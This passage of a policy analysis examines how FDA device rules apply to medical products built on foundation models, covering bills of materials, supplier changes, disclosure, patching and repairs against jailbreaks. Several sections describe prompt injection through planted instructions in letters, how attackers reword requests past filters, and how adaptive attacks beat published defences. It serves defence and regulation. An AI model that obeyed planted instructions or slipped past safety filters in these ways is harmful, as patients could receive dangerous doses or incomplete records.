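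The objection has more force when the patient is typing. She is supposed to send messages to the model, so sending one doesn't cross an important boundary. But while she may ask about any dose, only her clinician may change the maximum. If her conversation changes the maximum or makes the screen show a dose above it, she has exceeded her authority, and the manufacturer should treat the failure as a vulnerability. If the model only produces a foolish answer and the dose stays the same, it is better to treat the failure as a defect or foreseeable misuse, unless the answer itself could hurt her.

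Defining the security boundary by the dose also answers the objection that every product would be permanently vulnerable. Two products may contain the same easily manipulated model, but if only one lets the model set the dose, only that one needs urgent repair.

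## Tracking the model inside the product

When someone finds a weakness in a component, every manufacturer that uses it has to work out which of its products are affected. With ordinary software, this mostly means looking the component up in a list. A foundation model can go on the same list, but the manufacturer can learn much less from its entry about how the product will behave.

### How a software bill of materials works

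A software bill of materials (SBOM) covers the code the manufacturer wrote, the code it bought or licensed, any open-source code, and the components that all of this code depends on. The manufacturer may never have heard of some of those components. For example, if it licenses a Bluetooth module, it also gets whatever the module's developer used to build it.

Each SBOM entry gives the component's supplier, name and version, and its relationship to other components. In a premarket submission, the FDA also asks for each component's level of support (for instance, whether its developer still maintains it or has abandoned it) and the date when support ends. The manufacturer should identify all known vulnerabilities in the components, explain how it found them, and assess the safety and security risks of each one. The law requires an SBOM for cyber devices, and the FDA recommends one for other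 devices with software.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used networking library. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of software flaws, assigns the flaw a number and lists the versions of the library that contain it. Manufacturers then search their SBOMs for those versions, and hospitals that have the SBOMs for their devices can do the same. A match does not prove that a device is in danger, because it may never use the faulty part of the library, but the search reduces thousands of products to a short list that engineers can check.

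The URGENT/11 flaws, made public in 2019, show why the list matters. They were in IPnet, old networking software that its original vendor no longer supported, although some manufacturers still had licences to use it. The affected products included an infusion pump, an imaging system and an anaesthesia machine, which have little in common apart from that component. A hospital without SBOMs had to wait for each manufacturer to investigate and report back. With SBOMs, it could have searched for IPnet itself and seen from the support field that nobody was maintaining it.

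### A foundation model on the list

Given the purpose of an SBOM, the dosing device's hosted model belongs on it, because the model is the part of the product most likely to change. The manufacturer could argue that the model is an outside service and leave it off, but suppose it adds a line with the supplier's name and the model's name and version.

On Monday the assistant refuses to discuss doses above the clinician's maximum. On Wednesday the supplier relaxes an output filter because other customers have complained that it blocks harmless questions, and by Friday the assistant discusses those doses freely. The model's trained parameters (its weights) and version name have not changed. The SBOM is accurate all week but does not show the filter change.

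A version name may not identify the weights, because a supplier can use one name for whatever model it currently considers best. It also does not identify the manufacturer's standing instructions, which may differ between two products that use the same model. A software library's version number normally identifies the code that is running, but a hosted model's behaviour depends on its weights, instructions, filters and settings together, and possibly no single company has a record of all four.

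No established public catalogue matches safeguard failures to model versions. CVE includes some prompt injection flaws, such as EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, but the EchoLeak entry identifies Microsoft's product and not the underlying model. A manufacturer using the same model could not tell from the entry whether its own product was at risk.

Cataloguing jailbreaks would be harder than adding a new category to CVE, because a jailbreak's success rate depends on how the model is set up, whereas a given version of a software library either contains the faulty code or does not. The same jailbreak might work on a model 40% of the time with one set of standing instructions, 5% with another, and never behind a particular filter. A useful entry would have to record the model, its configuration and the number of attempts, and it would go out of date whenever the supplier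 changed a filter.

Even so, listing the model is worthwhile. If researchers report that a model readily follows instructions planted in referral letters, a hospital could find every product that uses it and ask each vendor what it has tested. The records assistant may be the most exposed of these products, but no law requires an SBOM for it, so the hospital would have to ask for one.

| SBOM entry | Software library | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
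|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Identifies the code | May cover several configurations | Identifies the weights if the copy is unaltered |
| Way to check the copy | Compare the file with the original | None for the customer | Compare the file with the original |
| After support ends | Keeps running without fixes | Stops when the supplier withdraws it | Keeps running without fixes |
| Known flaws | Public catalogue | No equivalent | No equivalent |

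When a supplier withdraws a hosted model at its end-of-support date, any product that relies on the model for a function loses that function the same day, unless the manufacturer has prepared a replacement. An infusion pump, by contrast, keeps working when one of its software libraries is no longer supported.

### Bills of materials for AI

The two main SBOM formats can already describe AI models. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. Between them they can record a model's architecture, training data, intended uses, limitations and test results. They can also record a file's hash, a short code, computed from the file's contents, that changes if anyone alters the file.

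This would be most useful for the hospital-run model. The hospital could record which open-weight model it started from, the hash of the copy it downloaded, the records it used for fine-tuning and the hash of the fine-tuned model. If the downloaded copy's hash matched the one the developer published, the hospital would know that nobody had altered the copy. If the fine-tuned model's hash later no longer matched the recorded one, somebody had replaced or modified the model on the server. And if researchers found a weakness in the original model, the hospital would know to test its own version, which might have inherited it.

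Records of training data might also help trace poisoned material to the models trained on it, but they will never be complete because developers do not know everything in that data.

For the dosing device, the manufacturer needs to describe the model as its developer released it and also record its own standing instructions to the model, the model's settings, the filters that it and the supplier use, and the date and results of the last attack test. It can give a version number to each item it controls. For the supplier's filters, it can record only what the supplier will disclose.

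### Supplier control under the quality rules

The FDA's quality rules incorporate the international standard ISO 13485, which requires device manufacturers to have processes and controls to ensure that suppliers meet the manufacturer's requirements. The manufacturer must document this in its files, and a security assessment of third-party software can form part of the evidence.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers keep custody of their devices' source code, the human-readable version of the software, for as long as the devices are in use. They can do this with backups or through escrow, in which an independent company holds a copy. When a supplier will not share its code, the FDA suggests that the purchase contract could entitle the manufacturer to the code if the supplier stops supporting it before the device reaches the end of its life. The premarket submission should also include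 a plan for updating or replacing third-party components if support ends or other problems arise.

These rules assume that the manufacturer can make demands of its supplier. A company that buys batteries can specify how long they must last and change suppliers if they don't. A small device company that rents a model from one of the largest technology companies has much less influence, and the supplier may not have built the model for medical use. The legal duty still stays with the manufacturer. If it cannot get the information it needs, it can only choose another model or design the device to depend less on the model's behaviour.

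### Pinning, stored weights and replacement

Version pinning is the closest equivalent, for a hosted model, to having custody of source code. The supplier lets the customer keep using one fixed version until the customer decides to switch. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes now. Hall Render recommends that companies also review their contracts and technical controls for audit rights, service commitments, incident response and contingency plans.

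A manufacturer should find out what the supplier has agreed to pin. If the agreement covers only the weights, the supplier can still change the filters around them. The manufacturer may not want to forbid that, because a new filter can block a newly discovered jailbreak within hours. A sensible agreement might pin the weights, allow urgent changes to filters, and require the supplier to tell the manufacturer about every change immediately.

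Pinning also preserves a model's weaknesses. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on the pinned version, the jailbreak will keep working until the supplier adds a filter or the manufacturer moves to a newer model. The manufacturer must weigh that risk against the risk that an untested update will weaken refusals that used to work.

Escrow is a poor fit for hosted models. A supplier would probably not deposit the weights of its best model for a medical customer, and the customer would need expensive hardware to run them. Nobody can yet fix a model's refusal behavior the way an engineer fixes a faulty line of code, so a stored model is mainly useful for keeping a product running and for reproducing a failure later.

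A hospital that runs the model itself can keep the weights for as long as it likes, but it has to find out about new weaknesses on its own. It needs a staff member to follow announcements from the model's developer and to decide when the model is too old to keep.

Replacing a model takes more work than replacing a software library. The manufacturer wrote its standing instructions for the old model and tuned its filters to that model's behavior, so it will have to repeat most of its safety tests on the new one. The manufacturer would be wise to test a second model in advance. The dosing device also has a simpler fallback, because the insulin calculation does not need a foundation model. If the hosted model disappeared or became unsafe, the app could ask patients to enter their readings on an ordinary form.

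### Detecting changes that nobody announced

Under the quality rules, a manufacturer must verify a device again when its design changes. Lenz points out that a generative AI device may change continuously, or its performance may drift, without any distinct modification to trigger verification. The manufacturer of the dosing device cannot respond to the supplier's new filter without knowing that it exists.

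The FDA discusses this problem in its non-binding August discussion paper. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three ways a device might change: the manufacturer updates or retrains it, the model itself continues to evolve, or the supplier updates the model. The agency asks how manufacturers should detect supplier-made changes and judge their effect on safety. According to Covington, it mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to do this.

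A contract works only if the supplier knows which changes matter. An engineer who adjusts a filter for millions of customers is unlikely to realise that one of them uses it in an insulin assistant. So the manufacturer also needs to test the device regularly, whether or not it has been told of a change.

Innolitics proposed such a test in October 2024, in questions it submitted to the FDA. The manufacturer would run a standard performance test every night and compare the results with earlier ones, to detect unexpected changes to a cloud supplier's model. A month later, the firm suggested to the FDA's advisers that a leading AI model could generate test cases suited to each hospital. It also argued that manufacturers who monitor their devices this closely should need less evidence before sale. Innolitics' clients would benefit from that lower requirement, but the nightly test is a good idea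 either way. In its paper, the FDA considers a similar approach that uses the device's premarket results as the baseline for later tests.

A rough calculation shows what nightly testing could catch. Suppose the assistant normally fails an average of two out of 200 attack prompts a night, or 1%, and the manufacturer investigates whenever six or more succeed. If the results are independent, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every two months. If an update triples the failure rate to 3%, the test has a 56% chance of raising the alarm on the first night and a 91% chance within three nights.

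Smaller changes would take much longer to show up, and the test would miss any weakness that the 200 prompts don't cover. For example, an update might leave the assistant's refusals about insulin intact but make it more willing to tell patients to skip meals. The manufacturer should therefore replace some of the prompts regularly and keep a fixed core so that it can compare results from month to month.

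Suppliers monitor for attacks on their models and may ban the attackers, and a nightly run of jailbreak attempts looks like an attack. The manufacturer should get the supplier's permission and use a separate account for testing. Otherwise it could lose the account its patients depend on.

### Confidential files on foundation models

External testing cannot reveal how a supplier trained its model or what weaknesses the supplier already knows about. In the same paper, the FDA asks whether suppliers might give it this information directly, in what it calls a Foundation Model Device Master File.

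The FDA already accepts master files from companies that supply parts of other companies' products. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), compares the idea to how the FDA handles drug capsules. The maker of a gel capsule may not want its customers to know the recipe, but the FDA needs it to assess any drug that comes in the capsule, so the maker can give the recipe to the FDA alone.

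A foundation model file would work in the same way. The supplier would submit it voluntarily, and the FDA would keep it confidential. A manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own application if the supplier gave permission, and FDA reviewers would read it without showing it to the manufacturer. According to Hall Render and Innolitics, the FDA suggests that the file might contain:

- the model's architecture and the origins of its training data
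- the uses it supports, its known limitations and the ways it fails
- its results on health benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients
- its safety guardrails
- the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available

Several manufacturers could rely on one file instead of each trying to get the same facts from the same supplier. But filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

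One difference from capsules is that a supplier might revise a model several times a year, while a capsule's recipe stays the same unless its maker changes the product. A file describing the guardrails in March could be wrong by June, so the commitment to give notice of updates may be more useful than everything else in the file.

The other difficulty is confidentiality. The file might disclose, for example, that the model's refusals tend to weaken in long conversations. The FDA's reviewers would know this, but the manufacturer of the dosing device might not, even though it could fix the problem by limiting the length of conversations. The reviewers could ask the manufacturer to test long conversations without saying why, but it would be simpler for suppliers to share known safeguard failures with the manufacturers that use their models and keep only trade secrets confidential. Hospitals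 would not see the file either, and it would not help with products that never go to the FDA, such as the records assistant.

Suppliers may not file at all. The FDA concedes in its paper that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices are probably a small part of a large supplier's business, and a written account of a model's weaknesses could hurt it in a lawsuit. But a supplier with a file might win medical customers from one without. Innolitics thinks suppliers could use such disclosures to stand out from competitors, and suggests publishing the information in model cards, which developers use to describe their models. Publishing it would also solve the confidentiality problem, although suppliers would presumably leave out what they most wanted to hide.

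### Who should bear these duties

The FDA also asked who should monitor devices after sale. Arnold & Porter's summary mentions manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies as candidates. Digital Health Insights adds the question of what responsibility falls on vendors that do not own the foundation models inside their tools, which bears directly on supplier control.

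The comments that arrived by October disagreed. The provider groups whose comments Vaidya reported wanted developers to bear the responsibility. This is reasonable in that a clinic cannot test a foundation model, but "developers" includes both the model supplier and the device manufacturer, the two parties most likely to blame each other. When a supplier's update weakens a device's refusals, the supplier can say it never sold a medical product, and the manufacturer can say it never changed anything.

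The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) drew its comments from members that include device manufacturers, model suppliers and health systems. It wants controls after sale to be proportionate to a device's risk, and it wants the FDA to consider everything that stands between an output and a clinical decision, including review by a qualified person. This is a sensible way to measure risk, but provider groups have good reason to resist it, because a manufacturer could reduce its own burden by adding clinician review and leave the clinician to catch whatever the supplier's latest update had broken.

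Patients also commented, according to Reuter. They are the least able to take on any of these duties. The FDA's conditions for transferring a risk to users also apply to risks inherited from suppliers. A manufacturer can hardly meet those conditions if it does not know when its model changes.

Some of the disagreement is older than the discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device manufacturers, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways. Existing powers let the FDA hold a manufacturer accountable for its choice of supplier, but give the agency much less authority over a supplier that makes no medical claims.

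The American Medical Association took a different approach in a brief published after the comment period closed. The brief gives physicians, AI developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities and holds each accountable for its own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). This seems the right principle for model changes, because only the supplier knows that it has altered a filter and only the manufacturer can test how the change affects the finished device. A hospital should answer for the settings it changes and for any model it fine-tunes itself.

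The FDA may not need new powers over suppliers to get most of this. Before clearance, it could ask every manufacturer that uses a hosted model to show either that its supplier has agreed to give notice of changes or that the device stays safe without notice. Suppliers that wanted medical customers would then have a commercial reason to agree.

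## Disclosing and patching a safeguard failure

A manufacturer that attacks its own device every night will find some weaknesses, and outsiders will find others. In either case, the manufacturer must confirm the weakness, tell the people at risk and repair the device. Section 524B requires much of this for the dosing device. The vendor of the records assistant could follow the same steps, but device law does not require it to.

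### The disclosure plan

Under section 524B(b)(1), a manufacturer applying to market a cyber device must give the FDA a plan to find and address postmarket vulnerabilities and exploits "in a reasonable time". The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an agreed process in which a finder reports a weakness and the manufacturer fixes and announces it. The FDA suggests that this process cover weaknesses reported by researchers and software suppliers as well as those the manufacturer finds itself.

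The agency also recommends that the plan name the people responsible, give a timetable for developing and releasing patches, and state how fast an update can reach devices in use. The manufacturer should list the sources it will watch, such as researchers, suppliers, the US National Vulnerability Database and CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. The two databases will rarely help with jailbreaks, so the maker of the dosing device would learn more from its supplier's notices, AI security research, forums where people share jailbreaks, and its own conversation records.

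In its 2016 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to acknowledge each report to its sender within a set time. An automatic reply can do that before anyone has looked at the problem, as Mindgard found when it wrote to Doctronic. Someone still has to try to reproduce the failure, which can take many attempts with a foundation model. If a reported jailbreak works on one attempt in five, an engineer who tries it five times has a 33% chance of never seeing it work, and might dismiss a genuine report. After 20 attempts the chance is about 1%. A useful report therefore gives the jailbreak's wording and the number of attempts. It also gives the date, because the supplier may have changed a filter since.

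Announcing a jailbreak is riskier than announcing an ordinary flaw. An advisory for an ordinary flaw can name the affected and fixed versions without explaining how to exploit it. The wording of a jailbreak prompt may be the whole attack, and it may work on other products that use the same model.

The manufacturer can warn people without publishing the prompt that defeats the safeguard. For a serious vulnerability, the FDA wants customers to receive a description of the problem and its likely impact, any protective steps they can take, and a statement that a fix is coming. The maker of the dosing device could tell patients and clinics that the assistant may name doses above the clinician's limit and that they should ignore any such dose. It should send the exact prompt privately to the model supplier, because only the supplier can retrain a hosted model or warn its other customers. Section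 524B does not require the supplier to respond, since the section's duties fall on whoever filed with the FDA. The manufacturer should therefore agree on a contact and a response time in its contract with the supplier.

### Two duties to patch

Section 524B(b)(2) requires manufacturers to make patches available for "known unacceptable" vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can reasonably justify. For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks (an unacceptable risk of patient harm), they must make patches available as soon as possible, without waiting for the next scheduled update.

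The statutory terms are confusing because the FDA reads "known unacceptable" to include some vulnerabilities whose risk to patients is controlled. The regular cycle also covers updates that only keep the software supportable.

The FDA leaves the length of the cycle to manufacturers but expects them to base it mainly on risk, so a surgical robot would need more frequent updates than a thermometer that only reports temperatures. But a low-risk device can give an attacker a way into others on the same network, and the manufacturer should allow for that too. An annual cycle would be hard to justify for a device built on a hosted model, because new jailbreaks appear all the time. A monthly cycle would give the manufacturer a fixed date for adding recent attacks to its tests and adjusting its filters.

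The manufacturer's duty after a jailbreak depends on the rest of the device. If the model sets the insulin dose, the manufacturer has to act at once. If a separate calculator sets the dose and the app shows only fixed text about the dose, the fix for the same jailbreak can probably wait for the regular patch cycle.

The FDA reminds manufacturers that when updates are not automatic, devices in use will run different versions with different risks. Hosted products can avoid this problem. The maker of the dosing device, for example, can change its cloud software for every patient in a single evening. A bad patch would reach every patient just as quickly, so it would be safer to start with a small group and watch for new refusals or errors.

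### The 30-day and 60-day conditions

An FDA regulation, 21 CFR Part 806, requires a manufacturer to report to the agency when it corrects or removes a device on the market to reduce a risk to health. A correction can be a repair, an adjustment or a new label, so a software patch can count. The manufacturer must send the report within 10 working days of starting the correction.

Most security patches do not need a report. The FDA regards a patch as an enhancement if it addresses only controlled risks. A manufacturer must report an uncontrolled one, but in 2016 the FDA said that it does not intend to enforce this duty if four conditions hold:

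1. The manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the vulnerability.
2. Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells its customers and users, identifies interim protections and makes a plan to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
3. Within 60 days, it fixes the vulnerability, validates the change and distributes the fix.
4. It actively participates in an information sharing analysis organisation, a body through which companies exchange news of threats, and gives that body its notices to customers.

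Neither period is a legal deadline for patching. A manufacturer that takes 75 days to patch loses the exception and has to report the correction. One that patches on day 59 keeps the exception, but may still have broken section 524B if it could have released the patch on day 10.

The maker of a device built on a foundation model may be able to meet the 60-day condition even if the vulnerability remains, because the FDA asks for a fix that makes the remaining risk acceptable. In one of the FDA's worked examples, a manufacturer with no patch ready tells hospitals within 30 days to disconnect a device from their networks. This controls the risk until the manufacturer releases a patch, which it does within 60 days. The maker of an insulin assistant could likewise switch off dose advice in the first week, then restore it with a calculator outside the model. The model would be as easy to jailbreak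 as before, but it would no longer set doses.

The FDA adds that a protection should not create more risk than the vulnerability it addresses, which could rule out a hastily built filter that also blocks requests for help after an overdose.

It is less clear when the 60 days start. The day the manufacturer learns of a specific failure that its existing protections do not contain is a more sensible starting point than a literal reading would give. Every manufacturer already knows that people can jailbreak foundation models, so if that knowledge counted, the 60 days would run out before most products reached the market. If this general weakness already leaves an uncontrolled risk, the product should not be on sale.

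The 2016 guidance is still in force, although it is six years older than section 524B. The FDA has added a cover note telling manufacturers to check the new quality management regulation, and its current premarket guidance still refers readers to the 2016 document for examples of controlled and uncontrolled risk. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the February 2026 revision of the premarket guidance was a "Level 2" update, a category for minor changes and clarifications. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the device centre's list of planned documents, does not include a revision of the 2016 guidance. Taylor reports that the top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising the guidance on AI-enabled devices and drafting advice on generative AI. The FDA could use either document to explain how the conditions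 apply to safeguards.

### A pacemaker update and a monitor with no patch

In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published claims that heart devices made by St. Jude Medical were open to attack. The security company MedSec had found the weaknesses but took them to Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer, and both firms stood to profit if St. Jude's share price fell. Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep manufacturers from first learning of a weakness when it is made public.

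A year later, on 29 August 2017, the FDA announced an update to the pacemakers' firmware, the software built into them. The pacemakers were by then Abbott products, and about 465,000 of them were in the United States. An attacker close enough to reach one by radio could have drained its battery or changed its pacing, although the FDA knew of no patients harmed this way. After the update, the pacemakers would accept commands only from equipment that proved it was authorised.

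Patients had to go to a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. The FDA published the failure rates from the company's earlier updates. In 0.161% of updates the pacemaker went back to its old firmware, in 0.023% it lost its settings, and in 0.003% it stopped working entirely. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have left about 750 with the old firmware, 107 without their settings and 14 not working. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors at their next regular visit.

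Manufacturers that patch an AI safeguard should publish how many jailbreaks the repaired assistant will stop and how many harmless questions it will now refuse, because clinics need to know both.

The second case had no patch when the FDA announced it. On 30 January 2025, the FDA and CISA warned about the CMS8000, a bedside monitor made by the Chinese company Contec and also sold under the Epsimed name. An attacker could take control of the monitor remotely, and once it was on the internet it sent patient data to an outside address written into its software. The FDA told hospitals to unplug the network cable, turn off wireless connections and use the monitor only at the bedside. If a patient depended on remote monitoring, the hospital was to stop using the device and find another. The agency knew of no injuries.

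CISA described the hidden connection as a backdoor. Researchers at the security company Claroty later argued that it was more likely an insecure design than a deliberate backdoor, but hospitals needed to take the same steps either way. Contec had sent CISA several firmware versions meant to fix the problem, but CISA found that the connection was still there. Anyone who reports a jailbreak should also be able to test the fix, because the manufacturer may have blocked only the example it received.

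### Whether a model can be fixed for good

Abbott could identify a specific change that fixed the vulnerability in its pacemakers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will be able to do the same for prompt injection. David C, a technical director there, set out this view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on the centre's website in December 2025. David C accepts that prompt injection and SQL injection look alike, but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix.

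A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the preceding text. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark which text is data or try to detect attacks, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

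David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model. An assistant in which the model alone sets the insulin dose would be a clear example.

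This argument depends on how current models work, so it might not apply to a future design, but experiments support it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was close to zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had mostly used fixed sets of known attacks, so they didn't measure how well a defence works when an attacker studies it and tries again.

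Results from 2026 are better for a few leading models, such as the two that held up in FAR.AI's July tests. But those tests covered weapons and hacking, where suppliers put in far more effort than any device manufacturer could. The maker of a clinical tool should therefore treat every repair to a model's behaviour as temporary and keep testing it.

### Five ways to repair a model

Suppose a researcher shows the manufacturer of the dosing device that the assistant will name forbidden doses. The manufacturer could change a filter, rewrite the standing instructions, have the model retrained, replace the model, or give the model fewer tasks.

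Changing a filter is usually the quickest fix. If the manufacturer runs its own filter, it could block the reported failure within hours. It can also measure the change's unwanted effects well by running stored conversations through the new filter. If the filter wrongly stopped 0.5% of 20,000 conversations a week, it would interrupt 100 a week, and some of these might be from patients asking what to do about a missed dose.

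But filters that look for known attacks are easy to get around. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, a post on the software company's engineering blog, explains that using a small AI model as the filter does not solve this, because an attacker can disguise a request so that the small model does not detect it but the main model can still interpret it. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more, but would make every reply slower and more expensive. In the dosing device, an output filter has an easier task because it can look for any dose above the limit, however the patient asked. It could still miss a dose that the assistant described indirectly.

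Rewriting the standing instructions is nearly as fast, and the manufacturer can do it without the supplier's help. It might add a rule about doses, or mark text from outside so that the model can tell it apart from the instructions. Microsoft found that marking outside text makes injection harder, according to David C. The effect of a rewrite is hard to predict, however, because the model interprets all the instructions together. A sentence added to stop one jailbreak may change how the assistant answers an unrelated question about exercise. In Nakao and Takemoto's robot experiment, a reminder to behave ethically made one small model refuse nearly all harmless orders. The manufacturer should rerun its full set of clinical tests after even a one-line change.

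Retraining takes longer, probably weeks, and for a hosted model only the supplier can do it. It has a better chance of covering attacks that resemble the reported one, since the model can learn from many variations of that attack. To check this, testers need to keep some variations out of the training and try them afterwards. If none of 300 attempts with the held-back variations succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the success rate for attacks of that kind is below about 1%. The result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. Retraining can also disturb behaviour nobody meant to change, including other refusals. A hospital that runs its own model would face the same problem, with fewer people to notice it.

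Replacing the model may take days if the manufacturer has already tested a substitute, and months if it has not. A newer model may resist the reported attack and many others, but it will have unknown weaknesses of its own. Any clinical behaviour may also change. For example, the new model might explain doses more clearly but be worse at noticing that a patient sounds confused. Replacement makes most sense when the old model has several known problems or the supplier is about to withdraw it.

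The manufacturer can also narrow what the model does. It might stop the model from discussing doses, show only approved text, or move the dose calculation into ordinary software. Switching off a feature can take minutes if the engineers planned for it, while building a dose calculator takes much longer. Narrowing is the only repair described in this section that can protect against attacks nobody has thought of, because a manipulated model cannot use a function that has been removed. Engineers can check the restrictions with conventional software tests. The drawback is that patients lose the function, so someone who relied on the assistant for help at night would have to phone a person instead.

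David C's blog post mainly recommends fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do. One rule it passes on is that a model handling text from someone should have no more power than that person. Under this rule, a records assistant reading a letter from an outside clinic could not place orders or send messages. The Record noted that the person who proposed the rule admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich measured the loss of capability from a more elaborate design that controls what outside text can influence. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

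Even with limited powers, the records assistant would still have to write summaries, and a planted instruction could make it leave out an allergy. The vendor could have ordinary software copy the allergy list from the patient's record and print it above every summary. Clinicians would then see every allergy the hospital had already recorded, but the assistant could still omit one that appeared only in the letter.

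In most cases the manufacturer should combine repairs, first adding a filter or switching off a feature, then moving the dangerous decision out of the model. It should also keep watching afterwards for any run of refused requests or failed commands. Attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack, as David C points out, so such a run can give early warning of the next one.

### What counts as a patch

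In a footnote to its premarket guidance, the FDA describes the updates and patches that satisfy section 524B as any "action that modifies device code to address a cyber risk". This description is straightforward to apply to a pacemaker, but it fits several of the repairs above poorly.

A new calculator or a new version of the manufacturer's own filter clearly modifies device code. The standing instructions are ordinary English, but they control what the product does, so it would be reasonable to treat them as code. Retraining changes the billions of numbers the program works with but none of the program's lines. When the supplier adds a filter on its own servers, the device becomes safer even though the manufacturer hasn't modified anything.

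The wording of section 524B also differs from that of the FDA's 2016 guidance, which lets a manufacturer remedy a vulnerability by telling users how to protect themselves, as long as this reduces the risk to an acceptable level. A manufacturer that responded to a jailbreak only by warning clinics to ignore certain answers might satisfy the guidance without having made a patch available under the statute, because the warning changes no code.

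The FDA seems aware that AI products can change in other ways. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the August discussion paper mentions changes to the model, prompts, guardrails, user interface and how the product retrieves information. The agency could settle the matter by stating that a change to any of these is a patch if it addresses a cyber risk. The current wording is a recommendation in a footnote, so the FDA could change it without a new law.

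Another passage in the premarket guidance could do more harm. The FDA asks for less security documentation for a modified device if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Its examples are new materials, new sterilisation methods and algorithm changes that leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity unchanged. Retraining a foundation model fits the last description, yet fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples has been enough to weaken a model's refusals.

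The manufacturer would still have to provide a software bill of materials and state whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. The FDA also says it will consider known security concerns regardless of the type of change. But a manufacturer that had not repeated its attack tests could truthfully say it knew of no critical vulnerabilities. The FDA should remove retrained foundation models from this category, and until it does, manufacturers should repeat the tests.

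### When a repair needs FDA review

The FDA typically does not need to review routine security patches before manufacturers release them. But manufacturers must submit a new 510(k) if a fix changes the device significantly, and the agency notes that a security change such as a new operating system may be significant enough to require one.

Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes to cleared devices, a change probably doesn't need a new 510(k) if its only purpose is to strengthen security and it has no other effect on the device, or if it only returns the device to the specification that the FDA cleared. A change probably does need one if it adds or alters a protection against significant harm, or if it could significantly affect clinical performance.

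Repairs to a foundation model will rarely count as changes made only to strengthen security, because nearly all of them affect the answers that ordinary patients receive. The maker of the dosing device might instead argue that a repair returns the device to its cleared specification. If the FDA cleared an assistant that never names a dose above the clinician's maximum, a filter that enforces this maximum restores that behavior.

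| Repair | Modifies device code? | New 510(k)? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier adds a filter on its servers | Probably not | Unlikely if the device still performs as cleared |
| Manufacturer changes its own filter | Yes | Unlikely unless clinical answers change significantly |
| Manufacturer rewrites the instructions | Arguably | Unlikely unless clinical answers change significantly |
| Supplier retrains the model | Unclear | Depends on the results of clinical and attack tests |
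| Manufacturer replaces the model | Yes | Likely |
| Manufacturer switches off a feature | Yes | Unlikely if the device is still safe and useful without it |
| Manufacturer moves dosing into a new calculator | Yes | Likely |

The calculator is the most durable repair in the table, but it is also one of the most likely to need FDA review. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers, so a manufacturer that files on the day it learns of the problem could still miss the 60-day condition. It can avoid this by switching off dose advice immediately, which controls the risk while the FDA reviews the calculator.

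A manufacturer that files for a modification must meet section 524B even if the FDA cleared the original device before the section existed. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* points out that the statute makes no exception for legacy devices, those too old to patch, and that the FDA's 2025 guidance did not explain how they could comply. A clinical tool built on an open-weight model that its developer has abandoned could have the same problem within a few years.

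### Changes authorised in advance

A predetermined change control plan could shorten some of these delays. The law that created section 524B also allowed the FDA to authorise such a plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without filing again, provided it follows the plan. Under FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices, first finalised in December 2024, a plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA listed guidance on such plans for devices in general among its top priorities for the 2026 fiscal year.

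The maker of the dosing device might ask for permission to adopt newer versions of the same supplier's model. The plan could require each new version to resist at least as many of 2,000 attack prompts as the old one, and to refuse at most one more harmless question per hundred than the old one did. Clinicians would check a sample of its answers, and the dose calculator would have to remain unchanged. If a version failed any of these tests, the maker could not use it under the plan.

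A plan could also cover emergency filters for jailbreaks that nobody can predict yet. The manufacturer would specify the kind of filter it would add, how long the filter could stay in place without a full review, and which harmless questions it must still let through. This would work well for repairs that only restrict the assistant, but it would be unwise to authorise in advance changes that let it do more.

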